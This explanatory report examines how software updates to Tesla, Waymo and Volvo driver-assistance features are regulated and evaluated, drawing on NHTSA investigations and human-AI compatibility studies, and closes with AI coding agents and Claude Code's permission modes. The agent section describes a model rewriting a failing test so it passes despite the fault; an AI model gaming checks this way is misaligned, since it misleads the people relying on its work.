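Only a few of the AI Act's articles apply directly to cars, because EU vehicle approval law is on a list of product laws that are exempt from the rest. When the European Commission adopts detailed vehicle rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Those requirements don't include the rule on substantial modification, which is in a different part of the Act. A carmaker therefore can't use the Act to argue that a change to a Level 2 feature needs no extension because it was foreseen. Vehicle law would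 need its own provision for change plans.

### A change plan for a Level 2 feature

Such a plan could work for the imagined motorway feature that changes lanes after the driver confirms. The authority would agree the plan's figures with the maker and approve the plan together with the feature. The figures below are illustrative.

| Permitted change | Test before release | Condition for stopping the release |
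|---|---|---|
| Retrain gap judgement, but never accept a gap below the approved minimum | Replay recorded traffic, including all known failures, and repeat the track tests with fast-approaching cars | Drivers cancel or override lane changes 10 per cent more often than before |
| Make steering and braking smoother within approved limits | Measure forces and lane position on a track | A car leaves its lane during a manoeuvre because of the software |
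| Give attention warnings earlier | Check that ordinary drivers notice them and respond at least as quickly | Drivers ignore a larger share of warnings |

The plan would exclude lane changes without confirmation, new types of road, higher speeds, weaker driver monitoring and any change that released the driver from watching the road. The maker would have to return to the authority for approval of any of these.

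The maker would release each permitted update to a small share of cars first. Suppose the authority wants evidence that dangerous lane changes, in which another driver has to brake hard, occur less than once in 100,000. The maker then needs about 300,000 lane changes without such an event, by the rule used above for the Dutch data. In a fleet of 40,000 cars that each change lanes ten times a day with the feature on, a first group of 1 per cent would need 75 days. A group of 10 per cent would need seven and a half days but would expose ten times as many drivers to any fault. The plan has to set the size of the first group in advance, because a maker under commercial pressure will tend to prefer a larger one.

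A maker that stops a release also has to deal with the cars that already have the update. Regulation 156 covers restoring the old software when an installation fails. A change plan should also require the maker to keep the previous version ready in case the new one installs correctly but makes the car drive badly. Tesla does not let owners return to an earlier version, so it would have to restore the old behaviour through another update or switch the function off.

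A plan of this kind answers much of the objection about delay, because the authority does its slow work once and the maker can then release each improvement as soon as it passes the agreed tests. The maker would also find it harder to pass off a large change as minor, because the change has to be on a list the maker wrote before it had a reason to call that change minor. The maker still decides whether an update fits the list, so the authority would need to receive the test results for each release and audit some of them.

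### Software whose effects are hard to bound

Learned software poses the hardest problem for a change plan. In conventional code, an engineer can alter the rule for lane changes without changing the rule for merging. If one neural network handles both, retraining it on lane changes may also alter how it merges, or how it reacts to roadworks, even if the new data includes no roadworks. The maker can honestly describe the purpose of such a change without knowing all its effects.

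One response is to have separate, conventional software check each manoeuvre the network proposes and block any that breaks an approved limit, such as a minimum gap, a maximum speed or a maximum braking force. The maker could then retrain the network freely within those limits, and the authority would mainly need to examine the software that enforces them.

These checks work only for quantities that the car measures correctly. A speed cap is simple to enforce if the car knows the speed limit. A rule against entering a junction on red does little if the car mistakes the red light for green, because the checking software relies on the same cameras and perhaps the same network. Independent sensors would help, at extra cost, but Tesla's cars rely on cameras. The limits therefore protect much better against control errors than against perception errors, which are among the faults that NHTSA is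 investigating in FSD.

Repeating the original approval tests after each retraining can reveal some side effects. The maker would compare the new version with the old one in every situation tested, including those where it did not mean to change how the feature behaves. The authority should keep some of these situations secret, or the maker may train the software to pass them. Even a large set of tests will omit unusual combinations, such as a temporary lane marking in low sun, so staged release and monitoring would still be necessary.

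A change plan is suitable for retraining a network of the same design for a narrow purpose, because the previous version provides a meaningful comparison and most of its behaviour should stay the same. If the maker replaces the network with one ten times as large, as Musk described for version 15, it should need a new decision on that specific version rather than relying on a change plan, with tests across the whole range of roads on which drivers may use the feature.

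## Whether software remedies have fixed the defects

The case for releasing updates freely depends on later corrections working, and installation figures can't show whether they do. NHTSA has opened recall queries into Tesla's Autosteer remedy and a remedy by the robotaxi company Waymo. Its investigations of FSD also raise doubts about whether updates that Tesla released without a recall worked.

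### The query into the Autosteer remedy

NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 on 25 April 2024, about four and a half months after Tesla began sending out the remedy. The agency already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed, most of them reported under the standing order on crashes involving automation features. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the summary that opened the query, lists no injuries from these crashes. The crashes fell into the same three groups as those that led to the recall.

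| Type of crash | Before the remedy | With the remedy installed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Front of the Tesla struck something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer inadvertently | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| **Total** | **467** | **20** |

The mix of crashes barely changed. If the single-pull option had prevented many of the inadvertent-cancellation crashes while other types stayed as common, the share of cancellation crashes should have fallen. But 20 crashes are too few to rule out such an effect. Even if the remedy had halved the cancellation crashes and affected nothing else, five or more would appear among 20 by chance about one time in eight.

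The single-pull option also had little chance to work on cars already on the road, because it was off by default. Owners who turned it on could turn it off just as easily, even while driving, as NHTSA found in its tests. The agency asked Tesla how many cars had the option active each week. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the option failed or few drivers used it.

NHTSA also tested the warnings at its research centre. With the cabin camera covered, it could not identify any difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. This result is relevant to recalled cars without a cabin camera, which monitor attention in other ways, such as by sensing hands on the wheel. The test was preliminary, and it does not show whether larger text made the warnings more effective or how the software performs with a working camera.

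Tesla had meanwhile changed the sensitivity and sampling period of the remedy's stricter monitoring, which begins when a driver switches on Autopilot. NHTSA did not say whether this made the check stricter or more lenient, but a car that Tesla counts as remedied may no longer run the remedy as first released. Unlike a replaced brake hose, a software remedy can become stronger or weaker with a later update, without affecting the completion rate.

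Two other updates addressed problems that NHTSA had pointed out to Tesla before the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes caused by sliding on wet roads, and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. Tesla did not include either update in the recall, and NHTSA asked why. The updates raise the legal question of whether they corrected a defect. They also make the recall remedy harder to evaluate, because a fall in wet-road crashes might have come from an update outside the remedy.

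Tesla's answers are not public. Its first response arrived on 1 July 2024, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that the company requested confidentiality for all of it. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024), Tesla then had until 28 August to answer several other questions, including those on the single-pull option and the stricter checks near junctions, because the agency's system for uploading documents had changed. NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla a further week to submit attachments about the updates outside the recall.

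The public file appears to end there. NHTSA has not announced a finding on whether the remedy is adequate, and the query still seems to be open more than two and a half years after it began.

### The move to cameras only

Until 2021, Tesla's driver-assistance features used both radar and cameras. Radar measures an object's distance and closing speed from the echoes of radio waves. Glare does not affect it, and it generally works better than a camera in fog and dust. A camera records far more detail, including lane markings and the colour of traffic lights, but the software has to estimate distance from the images, which it can't do if sunlight washes them out.

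In mid-2021 Tesla began moving to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. It developed a degradation detection system that is supposed to warn the driver when visibility is too poor for the cameras. Tesla delivered this system to new and existing cars in a software update.

Owners of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars soon complained of "phantom braking", in which a car slowed sharply on a clear road, typically losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts such reports for about 25,900 cars and notes that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data aligned with the change to cameras. Tesla released two updates in February and March 2022 to address the problem. NHTSA later recorded 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. It closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without a recall, having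 found no collisions.

This is fairly good evidence that the braking became less common, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. NHTSA had received 215 complaints in the first weeks of 2022, and the later counts cover the same model years, so lower mileage alone cannot explain so large a fall. But complaints also depend on publicity, and NHTSA observed that they had coincided with a recall, press coverage and the opening of the investigation. Some drivers may also have stopped reporting a fault that they had learned to override with the accelerator.

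A fix for false braking can create a different danger, because software that brakes less readily for shadows may also brake less readily for a real obstacle that it detects poorly. Complaints about phantom braking would fall whether or not that happened. In its July 2026 letter about FSD, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility. For each change, Tesla must give the FSD version, the release date, the number of false alarms and missed hazards in its tests, and any trade-off between the two.

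### FSD in poor visibility

NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD in poor visibility (PE24031) in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026, when it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before impact.

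Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 under the standing order on 27 June 2024, and started work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. In April 2025 it said that "direct photon counting" had eliminated the glare problem. Almost a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

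According to Tesla's own analysis, the update to the detection system "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weak claim, because an earlier warning might affect a crash without preventing it if the driver doesn't react in time. Even if the update would have prevented all three, the other six would still have happened. The nine known cases are also not a representative sample, so they don't show that the update prevents a third of such crashes generally.

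The count of known crashes is also incomplete. NHTSA found further crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's responses, and in each, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting in some periods. If Tesla's record-keeping and software both improved, the number of known crashes could rise even as the roads became safer.

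In its July letter, NHTSA tried to reconstruct how the system had changed. Tesla must describe how each version of its detection strategy from 2020 to 2026 used cameras and other sensors, and which conditions each version could and could not recognise. It must also state how long the system took to notice an obstruction, warn the driver and switch itself off. NHTSA also asked for any performance comparisons Tesla had made between versions.

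The agency also wanted everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us," which it described as particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a system that uses only cameras. The document isn't public, so it can't be used as evidence that Tesla's engineers wanted to keep radar.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, with fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond properly. NHTSA has not announced a conclusion.

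### Traffic violations and a fix at one junction

When NHTSA opened PE25012, its investigation of traffic violations by FSD, in October 2025, it knew of 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes, and 23 reported injuries. Complaints in the file grew from 44 to 62 by December. Cars had run red lights several times at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the fault might be repeatable. The agency understood that Tesla had since acted to address the problem there.

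A repeatable fault is easier to check than a rare one because investigators can drive through the Joppa junction many times with the old software and again with the new. But success there would not show that FSD had improved at traffic lights elsewhere. NHTSA did not explain what Tesla had changed, and a correction to the map of one junction, for instance, would leave the same weakness at every other junction with a similar layout. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked for the versions of both FSD and the map data at each incident.

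Some incidents also resemble a fault from the February 2023 recall. NHTSA listed four crash reports, six complaints and one media report of FSD going straight from a turn-only lane or turning from a lane meant for going straight. The 2023 remedy made the car signal when it left a turn lane but did not prevent it from leaving, so the remedy may have worked as Tesla described while leaving much of the danger in place. NHTSA's summary does not give dates or software versions for these incidents, so some may have involved cars without the remedy.

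The agency seems neither to have closed this investigation nor to have moved it to the next stage.

### Waymo's school-bus remedy

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after one of its driverless taxis drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, close to children who were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 similar violations by Waymo taxis since the start of its school year. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had developed a fix and would file a recall.

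Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. A taxi that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could set off again before the bus had switched off its red lights or folded in its stop sign, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Every affected taxi already had the new software, which Waymo could ensure because it owns them all. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said the updates, complete by 17 November, had made the taxis better than human drivers in this respect, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

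The Austin school district was not convinced, and told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The NTSB, the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened its own investigation, which includes incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of the taxis because most of the known incidents had happened after the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026).

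The later incidents are strong evidence that the remedy did not fully fix the defect. Every taxi had the update, so Waymo can't blame owners who postponed the installation, and no inattentive driver shares the responsibility. NHTSA still has to establish whether the same fault caused the later incidents. Engadget, in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reported that identifying the causes is one of the query's aims.

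The same facts are weak evidence of how much the remedy helped. If the school year began in mid-August 2025, there were about 13 school weeks before the update and, excluding the summer holiday, roughly 39 between the update and the query. If the taxis kept driving the same distance each week and the remedy did nothing, about three-quarters of the incidents would fall after the update. But if there were 20 incidents before the update and 25 after it, most would still fall after it, even though the weekly rate had dropped by more than half.

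Waymo's record is easier for outsiders to check than Tesla's. Anyone on a school bus can see a taxi drive past it, so the school district could count violations without Waymo's data. When NHTSA opened its first investigation, it also published an estimate that the fleet drove about two million miles a week. The best denominator would be the number of times a taxi encountered a stopped school bus, because miles driven at night or in August carry almost none of this risk. Waymo's zero citations since March are hard to interpret without that number, because the period includes the summer holiday. Citations also cover only violations that the authorities learn of and pursue.

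### Why a crash count is not enough

A simple count of Autosteer crashes can be misleading. NHTSA kept 216 crashes from the year to August 2023, or 18 a month. The 20 crashes with the remedy installed happened over about four and a half months, or fewer than five a month. A defender of Tesla could use these rates to claim that the remedy had cut crashes by three-quarters.

The claim would be unsound because the two figures cover different amounts of driving. Any car with Autopilot could add to the count in the earlier period, but in the later one a car counted only after it had installed the remedy, which Tesla released gradually. NHTSA's count was also preliminary, and the agency may not have received reports of some crashes. Drivers may have used Autopilot less after the recall publicity, or switched to FSD, which NHTSA excluded from the query.

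The useful way to compare software versions is by crash rate, which is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven with the feature on and that version installed. A version that most cars run for only three weeks will nearly always have fewer crashes than one they run for six months. If a version had 40 crashes in 200 million miles and its replacement had 20 in 50 million, the count halved but the rate doubled, from 0.2 to 0.4 per million miles.

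NHTSA asked for different mileage figures in its three letters to Tesla.

| Letter | How NHTSA can link crashes to software | Mileage requested |
|---|---|---|
| Autosteer remedy, May 2024 | Date each car installed the remedy | By week, with and without the remedy, and with the system off |
| Traffic violations, December 2025 | FSD version at each incident | By month, with FSD on or off |
| Poor visibility, July 2026 | FSD version at each crash | By month and driving mode |

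NHTSA asked for mileage broken down by installed software version only in its 2024 letter. From the other two sets of answers, it could count the crashes for each FSD version but would have to estimate how far cars had driven on it. That is difficult when several versions are in use at once, as in the summer of 2026. The agency also asked Tesla for the actual reduction achieved by each relevant update, which Tesla could calculate properly only with mileage by version. NHTSA would then have Tesla's result without the figures needed to check it.

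#### A comparison that could work

Comparing crash rates before and after an update is still not enough, because weather, traffic and drivers' habits also change. It is better to compare cars that have the remedy with cars still waiting for it over the same period. The following crash rates, per 100 million miles with the feature on, are invented.

| Group | November, before the remedy | January | Change |
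|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cars that installed the remedy in December | 10 | 6 | −40% |
| Cars still waiting in January | 12 | 9 | −25% |

The first group's rate fell by 40 per cent, but the second group's fell by 25 per cent without any new software. If the first group had followed the same trend, its rate would have been 7.5. Its actual rate was 6, so the best estimate is that the remedy reduced the rate by a fifth.

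This comparison works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the update. Tesla sent the Autosteer remedy first to cars with newer computers and a cabin camera, whose owners may drive differently. Comparing cars of the same model and hardware would help, and NHTSA asked for mileage broken down by model and hardware. Choosing at random which cars receive an update first would be better. Tesla already releases its updates in stages, so a random order need not make the full release take longer.

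Crashes are too rare for such a test to give a quick answer. If a remedy halves the crash rate and both groups drive equally far, an analyst needs about 70 crashes in total for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing the effect from luck. At the earlier rate of 18 a month, with half the cars remedied, that would take about five months, which is too long to withhold a safety remedy from a million cars.

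Tesla would have to use events that happen more often, such as slow responses to a warning or late braking for a vehicle in plain view. The number of warnings, which NHTSA also requested, is harder to interpret because stricter software gives more of them even if drivers are just as attentive. The test should also include crashes with Autosteer off, because a suspended driver can't crash with it on but may drive just as carelessly without it.

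#### What outsiders can check

Public crash records do not fill the gap. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, September 2026) reports a fatal crash in New Jersey in which Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, but the headline identifies the feature only as "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot". *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three further deadly crashes in partly redacted federal records. Unless the record identifies the feature, an outsider can't tell which remedy a crash might count against.

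In another crash, in October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed this, and the police had not released the car's model or software version, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The crash looks like the ones that led to the Autosteer recall, but if FSD was on, the crash is not evidence of whether the Autosteer remedy worked.

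Tesla could allow an independent check by publishing the miles driven and the crashes it knows of for each feature and version. Such totals would not reveal how the software works or who was driving. NHTSA could then release its own comparison even if the engineering documents stayed confidential.

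## Whether drivers notice and adapt when a feature changes

A software update can make an automation feature drive better but leave its driver less prepared. An owner who has used FSD for a year knows roughly where it struggles, and may watch closely there and relax elsewhere. If an update reduces mistakes overall but introduces some where the owner relaxes, the owner may not be ready to correct those. Supporters of free release argue that release notes, gradual rollout and driver monitoring are enough to prevent this.

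### A game in which the AI changes halfway

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested the idea with a computer game. They hired online workers to sort box-like objects into defective and sound, and an AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. The worker could accept the recommendation, or press "compute" to get the correct answer but earn nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, so a worker who accepted everything would break even on average.

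The researchers chose the defective objects at random, so nobody could learn to recognise a defect. Workers could only learn when to trust Marvin, whose errors followed a visible pattern (it might fail on every blue square, for example). The game showed them the result after each object.

After 75 of the 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. For one group, the errors kept the same pattern. For another, the new errors were a subset of the old ones; for example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. A third group received a version that also failed on objects Marvin had previously got right.

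Updates that introduced no new errors improved workers' results. When an update caused the AI system, Marvin, to make new errors, workers did worse than those whose version stayed at 80 per cent accuracy. They had to relearn when to trust it, and their results fell before stabilising again.

### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

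compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

Suppose the old system is right in 80 of 100 cases. The user has learned to check the other 20 and always corrects them, so together they get all 100 right. The new system is right in 85 cases, but it gets 10 of the original 80 wrong. The user still checks the same 20, so they miss those 10 errors.

| Cases | Old system right | New system right | User checks them? | Team right after the update |
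|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 80 that the user trusts | 80 | 70 | No | 70 |
| 20 that the user checks | 0 | 15 | Yes | 20 |
| **Total** | **80** | **85** | | **90** |

The system gets five more cases right than before, but the team gets ten fewer right. Compatibility is 70/80, or 87.5 per cent. As long as the user keeps the old habits, the team's errors depend only on the trusted cases that the new system gets wrong. Even if the new system got all 20 checked cases right, which would raise its own score to 90 out of 100, the team would still score 90.

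The game's payments give an idea of what this could cost. A worker who knew the old system's errors would earn $3.20 per 100 objects (80 × 4 cents). With the new system and the old habits, the worker would earn $1.20 (70 × 4 cents minus 10 × 16 cents), and after learning the new errors, $3.40 (85 × 4 cents). Sorting 100 objects with outdated habits would therefore cost the worker $2.00. At a gain of 20 cents per 100 objects after relearning, it would take 1,000 objects to recover that loss, and another incompatible update might arrive before then.

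In driving, even a compatibility score close to 100 per cent can be too low. Suppose an old version handles 99,900 of 100,000 junctions correctly and the driver catches the errors at the other 100. A new version makes only 60 errors, but 50 of them are at junctions that the old one handled correctly. Errors have fallen by 40 per cent, and the new version still handles about 99.95 per cent of the junctions that the old one did, but a driver with the old habits is unprepared for those 50 errors.

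### Why retraining produces new errors

Developers normally train a model to be right as often as possible, regardless of which cases the previous version got right. To see how much this matters, Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict whether a convict would reoffend, a hospital patient would die or a borrower would default. The first model in each pair learned from 200 examples and the second from 5,000. The second always performed better, but compatibility ranged from only 40 to 76 per cent. Few routine updates involve such a large increase in training data, so these scores may exaggerate the problem.

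The researchers' remedy was to change what the model is trained to minimise. Ordinary training minimises a loss, *L*, that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. They added a second term:

new loss = *L* + λ × *D*

*D* is the loss on only the cases that the old model got right, so mistakes on those cases carry an extra penalty for the new model. The developer sets the size of that penalty by choosing λ. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy more.

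They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's predictions, but a model trained this way tends to copy the old one's mistakes as well as its successes. Tesla also used imitation to distill v14 Lite, but from the full v14 rather than version 12.6, which owners of older cars knew. Imitating v14 would not by itself preserve the behaviour of 12.6, which could help explain why some of those owners reported new indecision or braking.

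A carmaker could calculate a similar score from the kind of replayed traffic that a change plan would require. Engineers would have to include situations that the old version handled well. They would also have to define a correct response, which is harder for a merge than for a box.

### How far the game resembles driving

Bansal and colleagues mention Tesla's over-the-air Autopilot updates as a setting with similar problems, but they did not test drivers. Unlike the workers in their study, who could not see that Marvin was wrong before accepting its answer, a driver can see a red light and notice that the car isn't slowing. A driver who watches constantly, as a Level 2 feature requires, can catch a new error as readily as an old one if there is time to react. Compatibility matters for drivers who instead decide from experience when to watch.

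Drivers, however, get much less feedback than the workers, who learned after every object whether Marvin had been right. If an update makes the software turn across traffic too readily, a driver may notice only when another car is coming. Workers also saw 75 objects after the update, whereas a commuter who passes a junction twice every working day needs seven and a half weeks to pass it 75 times. Tesla sent out two builds of v14 Lite within about three weeks in the summer of 2026, so the car's software might change again before the commuter had learned how it behaved at that junction.

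### What Tesla users told interviewers

Many drivers probably relax with experience. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023), Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues interviewed 103 users of the two features. Autopilot users became complacent over time and stopped monitoring it properly. Some drove hands-free with weights on the steering wheel, let their minds wander or slept. FSD Beta, by contrast, required constant supervision because it was unfinished.

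These accounts suggest that drivers adjust their attention to how reliable a feature seems. If so, an update that removes the frequent small mistakes that kept drivers alert could make FSD less safe, even without introducing a new kind of error, because drivers could be less prepared for the rare serious mistakes. This is an inference, because the researchers did not compare the same users before and after a particular update. People may also misremember their own behaviour or describe it too favourably, and interviews with volunteers can't establish how many Tesla owners behave this way.

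Drivers may also know that they trust a feature too much and rely on it anyway. The title of a later interview study, Nordhoff and Hagenzieker's *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’* (2024), quotes a driver who admitted as much. Such a driver would learn nothing new from a release note that reminded them to pay attention.

### A Volvo trial with two real updates

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research organisation, has studied drivers on real roads with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One of these studies, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), covered 29 people in the Boston area who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist feature steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep hold of the wheel.

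Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project. The first update, in June 2017, kept the steering support on through tunnels, curves and exits where it had often dropped out. The second, in July 2018, made the hands-on-wheel warning more urgent, with a symbol that turned from amber to red and repeated tones that sped up into pulses. The researchers grouped the drivers by software version and measured how often they did something that needed their eyes and hands, such as eating or using a phone.

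| Group | Software | Emphasis of the training | Time distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| A (10 drivers) | Original | Limits of the system | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | After the first update | Limits of the system | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | After both updates | Benefits of the system | 31.8% | 33.7% |

In groups A and B, distraction more than tripled within a month, while group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. The updates may not explain this difference, because the researchers had also changed the training and recruited people who drove more on highways. Group C also covered more than twice as many hours as either of the others. Reagan said the team "couldn't say for sure" that the differences came from the software, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*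 (2024).

The trial included real updates, but each person drove only one version, so it did not observe anyone adapting to a change. Its most useful finding here is that attention fell quickly. If drivers relax within two weeks, most owners will have relaxed before an update arrives and may carry habits from the old version to the new one.

Even the researchers struggled to find out what Volvo had changed. The dealer's paperwork confirmed the first update but gave little detail. A researcher who knew the cars well had to drive a familiar route of about 60 miles to discover that the steering support now stayed on almost throughout, and was still unsure whether the warning sequence had become shorter. In November 2023, more than five years after the second update, Volvo representatives told the team that the updates had also let drivers steer more before the lane-centring support switched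 off, a change that an ordinary owner would have had little chance of discovering.

### How Tesla drivers learned the reminders

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), another IIHS study, followed 14 people who had never used a feature of this kind as each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention by sensing force on the steering wheel and did not use the cabin camera. If it sensed no force, it displayed a message and a flashing blue light, then added sounds, then slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

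The drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26 per cent, while the rate of escalated ones fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore a reminder before it escalated. In the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and drivers looked away from the road more. Once a reminder stopped, they took their hands off again about a second sooner than in the first week.

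The cars ran twelve Tesla software versions during the project, so some drivers may have received an update partway through their month. Mueller and colleagues did not examine whether the versions affected drivers' behaviour. The sample is small, and 12 of the 16 lockouts came from one person. For about a third of the first-stage reminders, the researchers could not tell where the driver was looking, often because of darkness or sunglasses. All the versions predate the Autosteer recall of December 2023.

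The study still provides evidence of what drivers can learn quickly. They received a first-stage reminder roughly every four miles in the first week, so they had plenty of practice. If an update changed the timing of the reminders, drivers would probably notice within days. An update that made the car misjudge one junction in a thousand would give them far fewer chances to learn. Drivers may therefore adapt faster to changes in how the car monitors them than to changes in how it drives.

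### Are release notes enough?

Release notes work best for changes that the maker can describe as a rule. When Tesla removed the option to exceed the speed limit by a fixed number of miles per hour, it could explain the change to owners in one sentence. But when a maker retrains a neural network, it may not know which situations the new version handles worse. When Tesla released FSD Beta 9, a version with sweeping changes, Musk warned that there would be "unknown issues, so please be paranoid", as Consumer Reports reported. Because the issues were unknown, he could not tell drivers which situations needed extra caution.

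The update notes also have to reach the driver. If two people share a car, the one who installs the update may read the notes while the other drives without seeing them. Tesla's notes have listed a safety recall below new arcade games, and its notes in Europe reportedly omitted a lower speed margin. Neither of the IIHS field trials measured how many drivers read such notes, so they can't show whether clearer notes would change behaviour.

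Better release notes would still be useful. For each known change, the maker could describe a situation in which the car now behaves differently, such as "the car may now enter a roundabout sooner". It could show this to the owner during installation and to each driver the first time they switch the feature on after the update. If the maker has retrained the driving model and can't list all the effects, it should say so. Drivers would then at least know that their experience of the old version might mislead them.

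### Does gradual rollout solve the problem?

Gradual rollout limits how many drivers encounter a bad version before the maker withdraws it. For an obvious fault, this is a strong reply.

Releasing an update in stages is less effective against errors that arise from drivers' habits. Tesla's first recipients are often early-access customers who have asked for new software and may watch it unusually closely. They could catch mistakes that an ordinary owner would miss, and the maker might conclude from their safe driving that the update was ready for everyone. The other owners still have to relearn the feature when they get the update, however slowly the maker releases it. To measure this problem, a maker would have to include ordinary owners in the first group and compare their reactions before and after the update.

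### Does monitoring make the driver's knowledge unnecessary?

Driver monitoring is the best of the three replies because drivers don't need to know what has changed if the car can keep them watching the road at all times. Mueller's results partly support this by showing that monitoring can change behaviour. Drivers responded to the reminders and had fewer escalations as the month went on.

The drivers learned to satisfy the steering-wheel sensor, which was easier than paying attention. The sensor was also a poor guide to what they were doing, since about half of the first-stage reminders went to drivers who already had at least one hand on the wheel. Mueller told IIHS that better safeguards were needed to ensure the changed behaviour meant more attentive driving. Crashes in cars with Tesla's Autosteer remedy also show that stricter checks don't prevent every lapse.

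An attention check that uses a camera to track the driver's eyes should be harder to pass with a nudge of the wheel, but it still can't detect what the driver expects the car to do. Someone looking straight at a red light may wait an extra second before braking because the car has always stopped there. After an incompatible update, that second could matter, even though the monitoring system would have recorded the driver as attentive throughout.

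The car's monitoring system could give earlier warnings for the first few weeks after a major update, especially on types of road where the new version behaved differently in tests. It would have to count those weeks separately for each driver so that someone who rarely uses the car doesn't miss the warnings. Too many extra warnings might teach drivers to ignore them, so the maker would need to test whether people braked or steered sooner.

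## AI agents whose model changes while the permission mode stays the same

People who use AI agents also learn from experience how closely to watch them, and that experience can become outdated when the model changes. The permission mode limits what the agent may do without asking, but the model determines which actions the agent attempts. A new model can make the agent safer or riskier even if the user has not changed any settings.

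### How the model and the mode interact

An agent combines a model, a surrounding program and a permission mode. The program sends the model the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model then proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The program checks the action against the permission mode and any rules the user has set, then runs it, prompts the user for approval or blocks it. It sends the result back to the model, which proposes the next action, and so on until the task is complete.

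How often an agent does something its user did not want depends on both the model and the mode:

unwanted actions carried out = unwanted actions attempted × share that get through

The number of unwanted actions an agent attempts depends mostly on the model, and the share that get through depends on the permission mode, the rules and how the user answers permission prompts. If a new model attempts twice as many and the same share get through, twice as many will happen.

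Most permission modes sort actions by type, such as reading, editing or deleting, not by purpose. Suppose a programmer lets an agent edit a project's files freely and asks it to make a failing test pass. One model corrects the faulty function, while another rewrites the test so that it passes despite the fault. Both only edited project files, so the mode allows both edits. The programmer will discover the difference only by reading the edits.

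A permission mode still offers more protection than a car's automation level, because the agent's program can block an action no matter which model proposes it. Level 2 requires the driver to supervise but does not limit what the feature can do.

### The permission modes of Claude Code

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, documents six permission modes for its coding agent, Claude Code.

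| Mode | What the agent can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read project files and run commands that only read |
| acceptEdits | Also create and edit files in the working directory, and move, copy or delete them there with common commands |
| plan | Explore and write a plan, but normally not edit the source code until the user approves the plan |
| auto | Read files, edit most files in the working directory, and do whatever else a second AI model allows |
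| dontAsk | Only what Manual allows unasked or the user has approved in advance; the program refuses the rest |
| bypassPermissions | Almost everything, with no safety checks on most actions |

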